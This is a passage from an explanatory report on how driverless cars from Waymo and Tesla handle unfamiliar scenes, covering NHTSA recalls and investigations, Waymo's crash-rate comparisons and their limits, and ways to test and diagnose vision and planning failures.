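In three other recalls, the vision system seems to have worked, at least at first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a Waymo taxi on a faster road could slow down after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but then fail to stop.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo taxis that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights had gone out. Waymo changed the software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it was examining happened after the change, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

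The third recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the collision based on Waymo's filing. The taxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The taxi needed to keep following the instruction while the officer was out of sight. A better representation of a single image would not have helped, because the officer was no longer visible.

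The incident with the patrol cars may be of the same kind. A car could identify every patrol car correctly and still lack the rule that drivers may not pass them when they are holding back traffic. People learn such rules from driving lessons, from other people, or by working out what the police are trying to do. The tests of recognition and binding in earlier sections do not measure knowledge of these rules.

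### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone. The company began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation of that software in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of that stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

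Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it.

Networks trained on varied lighting cope well with a new light source, but strong glare or thick fog can remove information from the image completely, and no encoder can then recover it from that image. The car can instead use another sensor, such as radar, or detect that its view is obscured and warn the driver in time. Detecting an obscured view is much easier than identifying a car in fog, and it is the task NHTSA is investigating.

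In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, the step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents (NHTSA, 2026). In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", though that suggestive title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

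The analysis was still open in October, when a Tesla drove through a California freeway closure marked by cones, flares and emergency lights and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that NHTSA is separately investigating 2.9 million Teslas over more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

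### Overall safety figures

Waymo has a strong overall safety record despite these failures. The main figures come from Waymo itself, which compares the crashes it reports to NHTSA with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. Its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
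|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, including those that other drivers caused. At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 1,020. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be roughly 74% lower. The data are public, and peer-reviewed journals have published the method.

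The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It therefore excludes the freeway closures, which would not have counted anyway because nobody crashed. None of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it reflects the traffic around Waymo's cars rather than how an attentive person would drive.

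An average over mostly ordinary miles is also a very poor measure of safety in rare scenes. Suppose that one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 miles in total, contained something truly unfamiliar, and that the taxis had an injury crash in one of every thousand of those miles. That would be about 265 times the average human rate, yet it would account for only 27 of the 180 crashes. The 82% figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average in the driving they mostly do, but they could still handle new scenes either well or very badly.

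Raw crash counts are even less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, but does not give the mileage needed to compare crash rates. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew.

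Tesla's figures are harder to assess. A letter from Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla receives no data from a crash severe enough to disable the car's transmitter, so its statistics may miss some of the worst cases. NHTSA also suspects that crashes in poor visibility are under-reported, because Tesla described gaps in how it labels its data.

### Preparing for scenes that rarely happen

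Driverless cars can't encounter every strange scene during road testing, so developers try to prepare for them in simulators. Engineers can take a familiar junction and change where a pedestrian steps out or how fast another car arrives. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and run its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This tests decisions in dangerous but mostly ordinary scenes, but not whether a camera system would make sense of an unusual one.

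A generative model could also draw camera views that no car has recorded, such as a flooded freeway at night. The generator would then combine the known concepts, and the driving network would train on the more varied pictures. This can work, as it did for the encoder trained on reshuffled animals and backgrounds, and in other training experiments variety helped far more than quantity. But if the generator draws water on a freeway wrongly, the network will learn the wrong appearance. Someone also has to decide what the car should do there, which was the part that failed in the flood recall.

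Tesla has also widened its training by using internet videos. Version 15 of FSD, which it began releasing to early users in November 2026, has a vision encoder trained on millions of them. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla credits the encoder with a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but outsiders can't check that figure without the underlying counts. Like CLIP's web images, the videos add variety, and they may also lead the encoder to form more reusable concepts. A lower intervention rate would not show whether the improvement came from the added variety or from more reusable concepts.

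Other measures reduce the car's need to generalise. After the spring incidents, Waymo made more use of information about planned closures, so that its taxis could avoid them without recognising the cones. This does not help with an unplanned police roadblock. Waymo's cars can also ask a person at a remote centre for help in unusual situations. The person can combine familiar ideas to interpret the scene, but either the car must first detect that something is unusual or the person must already be watching. The simplest measure is to keep the cars away from scenes they handle badly, as Waymo did with freeways.

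### What an outsider cannot separate

When a driverless taxi enters a closed lane, an observer at the roadside cannot tell which of at least four causes was responsible. The network may have failed to recognise the closure because it was a new combination of familiar objects. It may have recognised the closure, but the planning software then chose badly. The map or the list of closures may have been wrong, or the car may have had no rule for the situation.

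An engineer with the car's logs could usually narrow this down. If the vision system's output at that moment includes the cones and marks the lane as closed, the fault is in planning. If not, the next step is to search the training data for freeway closures of that type. The error is clearly a failure to recombine only if the cones, the signs and the freeway all occur there, but never in that arrangement. Companies keep both the logs and the training data private. For the Tesla crashes, NHTSA has asked for video, vehicle data and drawings of the path the system had planned, which should help to distinguish vision errors from planning errors. The public may see little of this material. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal crash records already limit what people can learn from them.

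A regulator without the training data could stage closures on a test track, starting with a standard layout and then changing one thing at a time, such as the spacing of the cones, the colour of the lights or the position of a patrol car. A car that passed the standard layout but failed an altered one would probably be relying on familiar arrangements, though its driving rules could be at fault instead.

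The record also leaves out successes. If Waymo's taxis passed 100,000 freeway closures correctly in the spring, 13 entries would be an error rate of about 0.01%, but with 1,000 closures it would be about 1.3%. People also drive into closed lanes, but none of these filings gives a rate for them. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) records the times safety drivers took control during more than 9 million miles of testing in the year to November 2025, but the freeway incidents happened in passenger service.
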